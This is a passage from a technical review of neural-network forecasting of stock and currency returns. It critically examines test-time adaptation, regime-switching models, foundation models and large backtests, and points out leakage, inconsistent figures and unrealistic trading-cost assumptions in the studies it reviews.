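1. Collect the 64 most recent input windows, each 96 days long.
2. Measure the network's average uncertainty on them by the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of a rise. Entropy is highest when p is 50%.
3. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, set so that 20% of cases in the validation period exceeded it, refresh μ and σ and make the forecast without gradient updates.
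4. Otherwise, take five gradient steps on γ and β. The loss adds up the entropy, the squared difference between the forecasts for a window and for a slightly altered copy of it, and a penalty for moving far from the previous day's values.
5. Forecast the next day's direction.

For forecasts of size, uncertainty is measured by how much the forecast varies across several altered copies, instead of by entropy. Wu and colleagues contradict themselves on step 3. In their account of the experiments, high uncertainty triggers the gradient updates, but in the algorithm it prevents them, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

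The procedure never uses the previous day's return, although that return is known by then. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident whether or not it is right. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 52% and the network forecasts that. If the updates push its forecast to 60%, its accuracy stays the same, because it still forecasts a rise, but the expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, increases from 0.692 to 0.705. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.693.

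Refreshing the statistics is safer but reacts slowly. The 64 overlapping windows cover 159 trading days, and the latest day appears in only one of them. The first five days of a crash therefore fill only 15 of the batch's 6,144 positions, or 0.24%, and barely change μ and σ.

### Results on simulated shifts and real markets

Wu and colleagues added three kinds of shift to hourly data from electricity transformers. For gradual drift, they slowly changed the mean and spread. In the noise test, they multiplied the noise by 1.5 or 2 for stretches of 96 to 192 steps. For structural switches, they redrew the size and timing of the repeating cycles at two or three points.

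| Shift | Version in the main table | Root mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Frozen | 0.28 | −0.31 |
| Added noise | Gradient updates | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Structural switches | Refreshed statistics | 1.62 | −20.80 |

The table reports only one version of the network for each shift, so it can't be used to compare versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that gradient updates work best under gradual drift, but the table includes only the frozen network for that shift. Their evidence is a chart in which the updated network has lower errors late in the test. All three R² values are negative, so each network did worse than a simple benchmark. After structural switches, the network's error was about 4.7 times the benchmark's. Refreshing μ and σ could do little to fix this, because a new cycle changes the order of the values more than their mean or spread.

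The market test covered SPY and QQQ, funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, and the euro–dollar exchange rate. The networks trained on data from 2000–2016 and forecast the next day's direction in 2020–2025. The table also gives Diebold–Mariano statistics, where a negative value means that a model had a lower loss than the frozen network.

| | SPY accuracy | QQQ accuracy | EUR/USD accuracy | SPY statistic | QQQ statistic | EUR/USD statistic |
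|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% | – | – | – |
| Refreshed statistics | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% | −2.78 | −2.29 | +4.35 |
| Gradient updates | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% | +6.81 | +8.94 | −0.11 |

An accuracy near 50% over about 1,500 test days has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so none of the SPY results differs clearly from chance. On QQQ, the 46.3% accuracy with gradient updates is nearly three standard errors below 50%. Forecasting a fall every day would score about the same if the fund rose on 54% of days. Minimising entropy can push a network towards the same confident answer every day, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often each version forecast a fall.

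On SPY, gradient updates had the highest accuracy but a significantly larger loss than the frozen network, while refreshed statistics had the lowest accuracy but a significantly smaller loss. These results can be consistent because overconfidence raises the loss without changing the forecast direction. However, Wu and colleagues note that the accuracies come from a separate run, so the two sets of figures may describe different networks. They also write that refreshing the statistics improved accuracy on both SPY and QQQ, but in their table it fell on SPY.

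A plainer contradiction appears in the EUR/USD result, where +4.35 means, under the stated convention, that refreshing the statistics made the forecasts significantly worse, but the note beside it reads "significantly better". If the sign is right, the method that Wu and colleagues recommend as a default reduced the loss in two markets and increased it in the third.

Wu and colleagues' trading results also need correcting, because the column headed "Sharpe" appears to contain t-statistics. For the frozen network on SPY, an annual return of 3.3% and a volatility of 4.6% give a ratio of 0.72, but the column lists 1.75, which is 0.72 multiplied by the square root of 5.9 years. Recalculated without the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratios on SPY are 0.72 for the frozen network, 0.83 with refreshed statistics and 0.59 with gradient updates. On QQQ they are 1.42, 1.69 and 0.60. Wu and colleagues do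 not mention trading costs and call the backtests illustrative. Refreshing did better than gradient updates on the two stock funds, but the results are too inconsistent to establish how much it helps.

### What reversible normalisation can and cannot repair

Reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, works on the network's input and output and needs no updates during use. It scales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, then reverses the scaling after the forecast:

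scaled input = (input − window mean)/window standard deviation

forecast = network output × window standard deviation + window mean

Normalizing each window by its own mean and standard deviation helps when prices leave their old range. If a network trained while an index was between 1,000 and 4,000, its inputs still resemble the training data once the index passes 6,000, because they describe each day only relative to its own window. When the data are returns, the same network output produces a larger forecast when volatility is higher. If the window mean is zero, an output of 0.05 becomes a forecast of 0.05% when the standard deviation is 1%, and 0.15% when it is 3%.

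The method cannot repair a rule that has changed. Suppose a stock used to regain a tenth of any fall the next day, so the network learned a weight of −0.1 on the latest return. With a window mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the scaling cancels out:

(latest return/s) × (−0.1) × s = −0.1 × latest return

If one fall now tends to lead to another, the network forecasts a recovery just as it would have without normalisation.

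Scaling also removes information about volatility. A calm window and a turbulent one can look identical after scaling, so if price falls reverse only in turbulent markets, the network cannot learn this unless it receives volatility as a separate input. Because the standard deviation comes from past days, the forecast for the first day of a crash still uses the scale from before the crash.

### Networks that switch between regimes

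A regime-switching model keeps several forecasters, called experts, and combines them according to the state of the market:

forecast = sum over regimes of (probability of regime × forecast of that regime's expert)

One version, the HMM-LSTM, uses a hidden Markov model to infer the current regime, then passes the input to the LSTM trained for that regime. The hidden Markov model estimates how likely the market is to stay in its present state or move to another. However, each LSTM trains on only part of the data, and none is trained for a new kind of crisis. For example, the two-regime linear model in the earlier test on industry portfolios did far worse than a forecast of zero in the Gulf War recession.

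In *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) report much better results for their system, AE-NodeFormer. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct data from calm days, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual day. One transformer specialises in normal days and another in unusual ones, with extra inputs such as the timing of earnings announcements. A controller adjusts the threshold between the two kinds of day and the weight given to each transformer. They trained the system on data from 20 large US stocks up to 2010 and tested it on data from 2017 to March 2025.

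All the models forecast the next day's price. Theil's U2 compares a model's error with that of a persistence forecast, so 1 − U2² approximates the R² for returns.

| | U2 | Implied return R² | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (a standard linear model) | 0.98 | 4% | 55% |
| LSTM | 0.88 | 23% | 58% |
| HMM-LSTM | 0.76 | 42% | 64% |
| AE-NodeFormer without the controller | 0.68 | 54% | 69% |
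| AE-NodeFormer | 0.64 | 59% | 72% |

Accuracy was 72%, compared with 54% for always forecasting a rise. But by Campbell and Thompson's measure, even the plain LSTM's 23% would be implausibly profitable. Whatever raised the scores probably affected the baselines too, so comparing the model with many rivals does little to rule out inflated results. One possible cause is the daily social media sentiment score, which most of the models received. If it included posts from after the market closed, it could reflect company news that moved the next day's price. Al Ridhawi and colleagues do not give a cut-off time for the posts.

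Their results at longer horizons are also hard to reconcile. Dividing each model's root mean squared error by its U2 gives the error of persistence, which is about 1.3 or 1.4 for one day and 2.4 to 3.1 for 20 days. If daily returns are independent, that error should grow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, to roughly 6. Averaging across stocks makes this calculation inexact but is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The data table also lists Salesforce prices from 1999, five years before its shares began trading.

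The results also do not establish that switching caused the improvement. Without the controller, the system always gives both transformers a weight of 0.5, so it never switches. This version still reduces average percentage error to 0.68%, from 0.80% for the team's earlier single-transformer model. Adding the controller lowers the error to 0.59%, so more than half of the total reduction occurs without switching. Al Ridhawi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose companies from today's S&P 500, which introduces survivorship bias, and that they left out trading costs. The two oil companies, ExxonMobil and Chevron, had the highest U2 values, 0.82 and 0.79, which the researchers attribute to commodity prices that the system cannot anticipate.

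*KASPER* (Oad, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim, reporting an R² of 89.5% on next-day returns and a Sharpe ratio of 12 for its three-regime network. In each regime, the gap between a day's opening and closing prices accounts for 84% to 89% of the inputs' total contribution. That gap is closely related to the same day's return but is a weak predictor of the next day's.

A table in reverse date order could explain the result. Oad and colleagues obtain the next close by shifting the price column one row. Their column name, "Close*", matches the tables on Yahoo Finance's website, which list the newest day first. Unless they re-sorted the rows, the shift would have given them the previous close, and the network would have been predicting roughly today's return with its sign reversed. This is a guess, because they do not describe the row order. They also took rival models' scores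 from other papers and did not include a forecast of zero return for comparison. In their repeated tests, the average gain was 0.0069% per trade, so a trading cost of 0.01% would have turned it into a loss.

### WaVeFuse and smoothed prices

In *WaVeFuse*, Bohra and Vijay (2026) forecast the next close of four stock indices with a network that has one branch for prices and another for technical indicators. A gate shifts weight between the branches as conditions change. Bohra and Vijay report a directional accuracy of 70.5% to 78.3% and an average Sharpe ratio of 3.69 after costs of 0.10% per trade.

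Before training, they smoothed the prices with wavelets. Their algorithm processed each training and validation block as a whole, so each day's smoothed value depended partly on later prices. The network learned to predict the next smoothed close. They do not clearly explain how they treated the test days. If they smoothed those as a block too, the inputs contained future prices. If they scored the forecasts against smoothed closes, they repeated the error that Sitaula and Opitz identified in earlier work. Removing the smoothing raised the average absolute error by 18.8%, more than any other change to the design. Replacing the adaptive gate with equal weights raised it by only 5.7%, so most of the reported gain does not come from adapting to regimes.

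Any gain is doubtful when measured on returns. Bohra and Vijay write that they tested the network against persistence, but their table of test results compares it with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. On Germany's DAX, the network's root mean squared error was 218 points, or about 1.4% of the index. Persistence would have done worse only if the DAX's annual volatility was above 22%. The buy-and-hold results imply an average volatility of 15% to 16% across the four indices, so the network probably did worse than persistence on the DAX. On South Korea's KOSPI, the threshold is only 9.5%, so the network probably did better.

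Other figures conflict. The average error for the Russell 2000 is 30 points or 0.78%, which would put the index near 3,900, about twice its actual level in 2023. The test supposedly covers 365 trading days of 2023, but a year has only about 250. The network had a directional accuracy of 70.5% on the DAX, but the trading strategy made money on only 46.6% of the days it was active. The accuracy measure compares each forecast with the previous forecast, while the trading rule compares it with the latest price, as an investor would have to do.

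### Learning online and declining to trade

Daily returns become known one day after the forecast, so a model can also learn from its errors. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) describes online forecasting as updating the model with each new observation instead of retraining it from scratch. These updates can erase patterns that later recur. One remedy, experience replay, stores old examples and mixes them with the new ones.

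*Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) tests online updating on daily US stock returns. Its system maintains several separate groups of recurrent networks and updates both their designs and their parameters as data arrive. Despite this updating, the best single network did worse than every neural baseline. Averaging the stock rankings of the best network from each group beat all the baselines and earned a much higher return after costs than the single network. Both versions came from the same continually updated population, so the difference between them is due to averaging.

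To measure the effect of updating a model, researchers need to compare it with an otherwise identical model that stays fixed. *When to Retrain* includes this control. It tests its retraining policies on a model that updates after every observation and on one that stays fixed between retrainings.

A forecaster can also abstain when a forecast is weak. Bohra and Vijay tested a rule that buys only if the forecast return exceeds half the standard deviation of the last 20 days' returns. The rule reduced the average annual return from 24.6% to 19.0% and the average maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, from 3.7% to 2.5%. On the DAX, the Sharpe ratio dropped from 1.96 to 1.76, so the lower risk did not fully make up for the lost return.

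The threshold rises with volatility, so the rule requires a stronger forecast in turbulent markets, where a model trained in calm conditions is more likely to be wrong. But a model with realistic accuracy would almost never trade under this rule. With a return R² of 1%, the forecasts have a standard deviation one tenth that of returns, so the threshold is five of these standard deviations from the average forecast. If the forecasts are normally distributed around zero, one would exceed the threshold about once in 3.5 million days. Bohra and Vijay's network exceeded it often enough to earn 19% a year, so its forecasts were far larger than a realistic R² could justify.

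## Backtests on many stocks over many years

A backtest applies a forecasting and trading rule to historical prices as if an investor had followed it at the time. A backtest on thousands of stocks over two decades can detect signals far too weak to show up in a test on one index, and it covers several kinds of market conditions. Its main weakness is that researchers have to assume what the trades would have cost, because nobody made them.

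### An LSTM on the S&P 500 from 1992 to 2015

The best-known neural example, now mostly of historical interest, is Fischer and Krauss's *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions* (2017). They tested LSTMs on the members of the S&P 500 from December 1992 to October 2015, using the index's membership at the time to avoid survivorship bias. The network used a stock's last 240 daily returns to estimate the probability that the stock would beat the median stock the next day. This target compares stocks with each other and ignores the direction of the whole market.

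Fischer and Krauss trained a new network every 250 trading days, using the previous 750 days. Each day, their portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest probabilities and sold short the ten with the lowest. They deducted 0.05% for each purchase or sale. Replacing both sides of the portfolio takes four trades, so costs came to 0.20% a day.

| | LSTM | Random forest | Ordinary deep network | Logistic regression |
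|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return before costs | 0.46% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Daily return after costs | 0.26% | 0.23% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.34 | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The LSTM classified 54.3% of its selected stocks correctly. Its forecasts were best for the stocks it ranked highest and lowest. When 200 stocks were selected from each end of the ranking instead of ten, the return before costs fell to 0.10% a day, half of what the trades would have cost.

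Profits fell steeply over the period, which the averages don't show. For an investor who put in $1 each day without reinvesting, profits after costs came to more than $11 in 1993–2000 (about 0.55% a day), about $4 in 2001–2009 (about 0.18% a day) and roughly nothing in 2010–2015.

### Why the profits faded

Fischer and Krauss suspect that competition eroded the profits as methods like the LSTM spread through the industry. The LSTM first appeared in 1997 and became practical on this scale only with the fast graphics processors of the late 2000s, so few if any traders could have used one in the 1990s.

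However, much of what the network learned was already public. It bought stocks that had fallen sharply over the previous few days and sold short those that had risen. Economists had reported in 1990 that such short-term moves tend to reverse. Fischer and Krauss wrote a simple rule that buys the ten stocks with the worst five-day return and sells short the ten with the best. The rule earned 0.23% a day before costs and 0.03% after, and its returns accounted for 52% of the variance of the LSTM's returns on purchases and 54% on short sales. Traders could compete for that part of the return without a neural network. The rest of the LSTM's return, 0.31% a day before costs, may have come from subtler patterns.

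Outdated parameters are a less likely cause, because Fischer and Krauss retrained the network every year. If the behaviour of returns had changed once, in 2009 for example, the training windows would have contained only new data by about 2013. Six years without profit suggest that there was less left to learn. The disappearance of a pattern is also a regime shift, and competition may have caused it, as it may have for the published predictors that McLean and Pontiff followed.

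The early profits may also have been overstated. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) repeats the test over 27 out-of-sample years. The accuracy broadly matches the original, but the daily returns differ noticeably, even in the years both tests cover. After 2008, the average daily return stays below 0.1%, and some years have negative Sharpe ratios.

Accuracy also declined over the 27 years, which suggests that calmer markets were not the only reason profits fell. When stocks' returns are closer together, a strategy earns less even if it picks the same share of winners, so calmer markets could have reduced profits but not accuracy. The spread of returns probably did affect profits, since the basic LSTM had its best year in 2008 and results were good again in 2020.

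The assumed trading cost is the weakest part of the original result. Fischer and Krauss charged 0.05% per trade throughout, but until 1997 US exchanges quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. On a $40 stock, the smallest possible spread was then 0.31%, and an investor who bought at the higher quote and sold at the lower one paid half of that, 0.16%, on each trade. Four trades a day would have cost 0.62%, against a daily return before costs of about 0.75% in 1993–2000, leaving an average profit nearer 0.12% than 0.55%. This calculation is rough because large stocks often trade between the quotes and spreads narrowed during the period. But a strategy that buys stocks just after a fall is also unusually exposed to bid–ask bounce, since those stocks are more likely to have closed at the lower quote. Exchanges finished switching to prices in cents in 2001, around the time the profits dropped.

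The crisis profits are doubtful for a similar reason. The random forest made $5.60 in 2001–2009, mostly during the financial crisis, when short selling was expensive or banned and spreads were wide. Fischer and Krauss acknowledge that a backtest cannot easily separate true mispricing from profits that nobody could have collected.

### Foundation models on US stocks

A much larger study by Rahimikia and colleagues, revised in November 2026, covers daily returns from 1990 to 2023 in 94 countries and regions. The US test alone contains 18 million outcomes for about 10,000 stocks between 2001 and 2023. Every model used only a stock's own past returns to forecast its next-day return minus the risk-free rate.

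The researchers used foundation models in three ways. They applied published models without further training, fine-tuned them on financial data each year, and trained the same designs from scratch each year on financial data alone. To limit computation, they made the models trained from scratch much smaller. Their versions of Chronos and TimesFM had 46 million and 20 million parameters, instead of 710 million and 500 million.

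| Return R² by length of input window | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.04% | −0.03% | −0.03% |
| Chronos, as published | −46.86% | −23.84% | −2.49% | −1.37% |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.02% | −2.30% | −1.85% | −1.89% |
| Chronos, trained on US returns | −3.18% | −1.43% | −0.65% | −0.59% |
| TimesFM, as published | −27.96% | −11.81% | −3.86% | −2.80% |
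| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −529.52% | −562.05% | −175.47% | −146.79% |
| TimesFM, trained on US returns | −34.09% | −16.32% | −13.53% | −14.75% |

None of these forecasts beat a forecast of zero. The portfolios look very different. The Sharpe ratios below are before costs and are for portfolios that give equal weight to every selected stock on the same side.

| Sharpe ratio by length of input window | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
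|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as published | −3.99 | −2.52 | 1.30 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −0.80 | −0.25 | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained on US returns | −0.07 | 2.56 | 4.89 | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, as published | −4.16 | −3.61 | −0.89 | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −2.90 | −1.67 | −0.38 | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, trained on US returns | −1.82 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 3.61 |

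Random rankings would produce a Sharpe ratio near zero before costs, so a ratio of −3.99 over 23 years shows that the published models' rankings with short windows were informative but backwards. Rahimikia and colleagues take this as a sign that the models extrapolate recent moves, although daily returns tend to reverse. In many other kinds of series, such as web traffic, a recent rise often continues, so moving from the pretraining data to the stock market resembles a concept shift. An investor could have profited by reversing the rankings, but only if they had known in advance that the rankings were wrong.

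Fine-tuning did not fix this. It brought Chronos's R² closer to zero at the three shorter windows, but the resulting stock rankings were almost useless. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, so a different fine-tuning procedure may work better. Training from scratch worked much better with long windows, even though those models were a small fraction of the size of the published ones. The published models did worse even though their pretraining data may overlap with the test years.

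Results for other published models varied widely. Toto had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with 512-day windows, close to CatBoost's 6.39, but its return R² was −110.78%, meaning its squared errors were more than twice those of a forecast of zero.

### How a poor forecast can produce a good ranking

The portfolio uses only the order of the forecasts, while R² also depends on their size. Suppose a model identifies the predictable part of every stock's return perfectly but multiplies it by a factor b. Then

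return R² = (2b − b²) × highest attainable return R²

Suppose the highest attainable R² is 1%, and a model's forecasts are b times the size that would attain it. The R² is then 1% at b = 1, zero at b = 2, −15% at b = 5 and −111% at b = 11.6. The last figure is about the same as Toto's. The stocks rank in the same order in all four cases, so the portfolios are also the same. Rahimikia and colleagues do not break down Toto's errors, so exaggerated forecasts are only one possible explanation for its R².

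An error that is the same for all stocks also leaves the ranking unchanged. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and a model's forecasts are all 2 percentage points too high, this bias adds 4 squared percentage points to the mean squared error. That equals the variance of returns, so R² falls by 100 percentage points. Errors that vary randomly from stock to stock do damage the ranking. R² combines all these errors, so it cannot be used to separate the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

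The other half of the puzzle is how so little skill can produce a Sharpe ratio above 6. With 512-day windows, CatBoost's portfolio earned 47% a year before costs, or 0.186% a day. Half of the portfolio's exposure was in purchases and half in short sales. If forecasts are normally distributed, the top tenth lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth equally far below it, so

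expected daily return = 1.75 × correlation of forecasts with returns × standard deviation of returns

For stocks with a daily standard deviation of 3%, a correlation of about 0.035 is enough, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.12% if the forecasts are correctly scaled.

Diversification then raises the Sharpe ratio by reducing the portfolio's risk. The US test has about 3,100 stocks on an average day, so the portfolio buys about 310 and sells short about 310. If the stocks' other movements were independent, they would nearly cancel out, leaving the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 0.12% and a Sharpe ratio of about 25. Real stocks move together, so the actual daily standard deviation was 0.46% and the Sharpe ratio was 6.4.

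A researcher who selects models by R² may choose the worse portfolio. Rahimikia and colleagues changed one setting at a time in models trained on returns from all countries. With 512-day windows, lengthening TimesFM's patches from 32 days to 128 raised its R² by 45 percentage points but cut its Sharpe ratio by 3.66. For Chronos, they narrowed the range of the bins from 15 times the average absolute return to twice that average. This lowered its R² by 5.6 points but raised its Sharpe ratio by 1.29.

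### More data and other markets

If a lack of data limits these models, returns from other countries should help. Rahimikia and colleagues expanded the training data from 131 million US returns to 445 million worldwide. They then added monthly company characteristics, such as measures of profitability and debt, as separate series, which brought the total to 1.7 billion values.

Adding foreign returns to the training data made CatBoost worse at forecasting US stocks. Its Sharpe ratio fell by 0.84 to 2.14, depending on the window. Foreign returns, like old returns, add observations from a different distribution. But the researchers kept CatBoost's settings fixed, and new settings might have suited the larger dataset better. The foreign returns raised Chronos's Sharpe ratio by 0.6 to 0.7 at the longer windows.

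TimesFM improved only when the researchers also added the characteristics, which raised its Sharpe ratio with 512-day windows from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's. The financial content of those series apparently mattered little, because the ratio was still 7.07 when the researchers replaced them with the same quantity of randomly generated curves. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from a larger and more varied collection of series, as long as it includes actual returns.

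The table below gives results for seven other markets, again with 512-day windows. Here, TimesFM's training data include the company characteristics, and CatBoost's training data consist of returns from all countries.

| | CatBoost R² | TimesFM R² | CatBoost Sharpe ratio | TimesFM Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1.08% | 0.13% | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| Taiwan | 0.16% | −1.54% | 1.15 | 1.16 |
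| South Korea | −0.24% | −2.22% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Germany | 6.30% | 7.69% | 5.90 | 5.77 |
| United Kingdom | 0.28% | −0.97% | 1.88 | 1.81 |
| India | 4.23% | 4.65% | 6.16 | 6.39 |
| Australia | 2.54% | 2.49% | 6.16 | 5.84 |

Results differed much more between countries than between the two models. Both models did well in Germany, India and Australia but poorly in South Korea. TimesFM's R² with five-day windows was close to −20% in all seven markets.

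A daily return R² of 6% or 8% is suspiciously high. Out-of-date prices and bid–ask bounce can create predictability of that size, so the German figures may reflect flaws in the price data more than the models' forecasting skill. Rahimikia and colleagues also caution that short-selling restrictions may have made some of these portfolios impossible to hold.

### What costs and time did to the profits

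Rahimikia and colleagues tested three levels of cost. Two were flat charges of 0.20% and 0.40% a day, and the third was 0.11% for larger companies and 0.21% for smaller ones. The table gives Sharpe ratios for US stocks with 512-day windows.

| | No costs | 0.20% | 0.40% | By company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, US returns | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
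| TimesFM, US returns | 3.61 | −2.43 | −8.48 | −1.76 |
| TimesFM, global returns and characteristics | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, global returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

CatBoost earned 0.186% a day before costs, so a daily charge of 0.20% was just enough to make it lose money. A daily charge of 0.40% adds up to 101% a year, about twice what the best of these portfolios earned, so no specification in the study's cost tables stayed profitable at that level.

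The charges apply to every position on every day, including those already held the day before, so they are too high for a portfolio that changes slowly. If the portfolio replaced only half of its positions each day, an investor paying 0.40% per replaced position would get the results in the 0.20% column. But the charges do not grow with the size of the investment, and most of the gross profit came from small companies, which are the most expensive to trade. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks and 0.16 among the largest.

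These costs are higher than those in the LSTM backtest. Fischer and Krauss calculated returns on $1 of purchases plus $1 of short sales, whereas Rahimikia and colleagues split $1 between the two. Calculated the second way, the LSTM's costs were 0.10% a day, half the lower flat charge.

Yearly Sharpe ratios also vary a great deal, but they decline towards 2023 for CatBoost, for the foundation models trained on financial data and for most of the simpler methods. Since the researchers retrained all of these models every year, outdated parameters are unlikely to explain the shared decline. As with the LSTM, the likelier cause is that the patterns themselves weakened. Recessions did not produce a similar collapse, and many of the models with long windows still made money before costs in the early 2000s recession and the financial crisis.

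### The same methods on a different target

If neural forecasts of returns fail because returns contain little pattern, the same networks should do better on a series with more structure. Jeremiah Bejarano of the US Office of Financial Research and co-authors tested this in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026). They applied about a dozen methods to 25 financial datasets, giving each method only the past values of the series it was forecasting. Twelve of the datasets contain returns on assets such as stocks, bonds and currencies, and five contain funding spreads. A funding spread is the gap between two prices or interest rates that would be nearly equal if borrowing were easy, and it tends to widen when money is scarce.

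The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) summarises the results by type of method. The R² here compares each forecast with the historical average.

| Median R² | Funding spreads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistical methods | 0.569 | −0.038 |
| Hybrid methods | 0.621 | −0.025 |
| Deep learning | 0.624 | −0.029 |

Switching the target between spreads and returns changes the R² for deep learning by 0.65, while switching the method changes R² by at most 0.06 on spreads and 0.01 on returns. The mean R² on returns is −0.258 for deep learning and −0.079 for the classical methods. The deep learning mean is much lower than its median, so the networks did very badly in some cases.

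A funding spread usually stays close to its recent level, so the historical average is an easy benchmark to beat, as it is for stock prices. If a spread has a correlation of 0.79 with its previous value, repeating that value gives an R² of 0.58, and the best linear forecast gives 0.62. The classical methods scored 0.569, most of the networks' 0.624, so the networks' score does not show that they had discovered something traders could use.

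Deep learning does seem to improve forecasts of spreads. Its median scaled error was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for the classical methods. Scaled error is usually a forecast's average absolute error divided by that of a forecast that repeats an earlier value of the series, so it is a stricter standard than R². The Office of Financial Research points to funding pressure around the end of each quarter as a recurring pattern that flexible methods can learn. Regulators watching for financial stress can use such a forecast without making trades that would erase the pattern.

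### Foundation models on five stocks

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin judged foundation models more favourably in a much smaller test. They forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead, using two definitions of return, for ten tasks in total. They compared six published foundation models, used without further training, with five networks that they trained separately on each stock. Each model received the previous 512 days of data and was tested on ten 20-day windows between August 2024 and February 2026.

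A foundation model had the lowest average absolute error among the competitors on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both for Meta, the lowest error came from iTransformer, a transformer trained on the stock itself. But on all six tasks for Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the best competitor did worse than a random walk, which here means a forecast of zero return.

Only Chronos on Amazon and Salesforce's Moirai on Alphabet beat the random walk by a statistically significant margin, both with a p-value of 0.042. The researchers list ten such comparisons and did not correct for their number. If no model had any skill and the tests were independent, two or more of the ten would pass the 5% threshold by chance about 9% of the time. A standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which neither result meets.

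The two significant results are also implausibly large. Moirai reduced the average absolute error on Alphabet by 23%. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, that implies a return R² of 1 − 0.77², or about 41%. Chronos's 8.6% reduction on Amazon implies an R² of about 16%. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves put the realistic limit on R² for daily returns below 1%.

The researchers seem to have scored TimesFM and Chronos on different days, which may help explain these figures. In the tables, TimesFM had an average error of 1.044% on Apple and did 3.2% worse than the zero forecast, which implies an error of 1.012% for the zero forecast. Chronos had an error of 1.209% and did 0.7% better than the zero forecast, which implies 1.217%. The two implied errors would match if both models had been scored on the same days. TimesFM may have had the lower error on Apple because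 its days were calmer.

Comparing each model with its own zero forecast partly solves this problem. Foundation models would still lead the other networks in eight tasks, but Chronos would replace TimesFM as the winner on Apple and JPMorgan, with gains below 1%. On Meta, a linear model that uses only the previous return would beat iTransformer, though it too would do slightly worse than the zero forecast.

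Even if the wins are real, they do not contradict the poor results of published models in the larger backtest. That backtest compared them mainly with CatBoost, which learned from millions of returns on thousands of stocks. In this study, each competing network had only about 2,500 returns on a single stock, so it could easily fit noise. A pretrained model can beat such a network just by making more cautious forecasts. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin recommend foundation models as a low-effort starting point when data are scarce, and warn against treating their results as evidence of trading profits.

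## Comparisons between liquid and illiquid stocks

If thin trading makes neural forecasts worse, a network should do worse on rarely traded stocks than on frequently traded ones. Researchers who have compared the two disagree, partly because they measure success differently. A small study of Pakistani shares reports poorer price forecasts for an illiquid stock. Much larger studies in the United States and China find that small, hard-to-trade stocks supply much of the networks' paper profits.

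### Nine stocks in Pakistan

Yaqoob and Abdullah (2025), in *Predictive Performance of LSTM Networks on Sectoral Stocks in an Emerging Market*, trained an LSTM on daily data from the Pakistan Stock Exchange to forecast the next closing price from the last 60 days of prices, volumes, moving averages and other inputs. They trained on the first 80% of each stock's history and tested on the remaining 20%. The last column of the table below is not from their paper, and the text after the table explains it.

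| Company | Business | Price-level R² | Test length at which persistence typically scores the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishat Chunian Power | Electricity | 0.95 | 110 days |
| Hub Power | Electricity | 0.92 | 78 days |
| Oil & Gas Development Company | Oil and gas production | 0.92 | 75 days |
| Fauji Fertilizer | Fertilizer | 0.90 | 63 days |
| Lucky Cement | Cement | 0.89 | 56 days |
| Pakistan Petroleum | Oil and gas production | 0.89 | 54 days |
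| Habib Bank | Banking | 0.87 | 46 days |
| Pakistan State Oil | Fuel marketing | 0.74 | 23 days |
| Gillette Pakistan | Consumer goods | 0.72 | 22 days |

Yaqoob and Abdullah attribute Gillette's low score to low liquidity and Pakistan State Oil's to its sensitivity to oil prices, but each explanation is based on a single stock.

Yaqoob and Abdullah did not measure the liquidity of any stock, for example by counting days without trades. Their discussion even gives consumer goods, Gillette's sector, as an example of a stable and liquid sector. The oil explanation fits the other companies badly, because the two oil and gas producers, whose income depends directly on energy prices, scored 0.92 and 0.89. It could still be right if Pakistan State Oil's shares react more strongly to oil prices than the producers' shares do, but they did not estimate how strongly any stock reacts.

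A simpler explanation is that some prices moved over a wider range than others during the test. A narrow range lowers price-level R² even when the errors are no larger than usual. If the network's typical error was 3% of the price for every stock, Nishat Chunian Power's score would imply that its price had a standard deviation of 12.9% during the test, and Gillette's score would imply 5.7%. A difference of that size between two stocks is not unusual.

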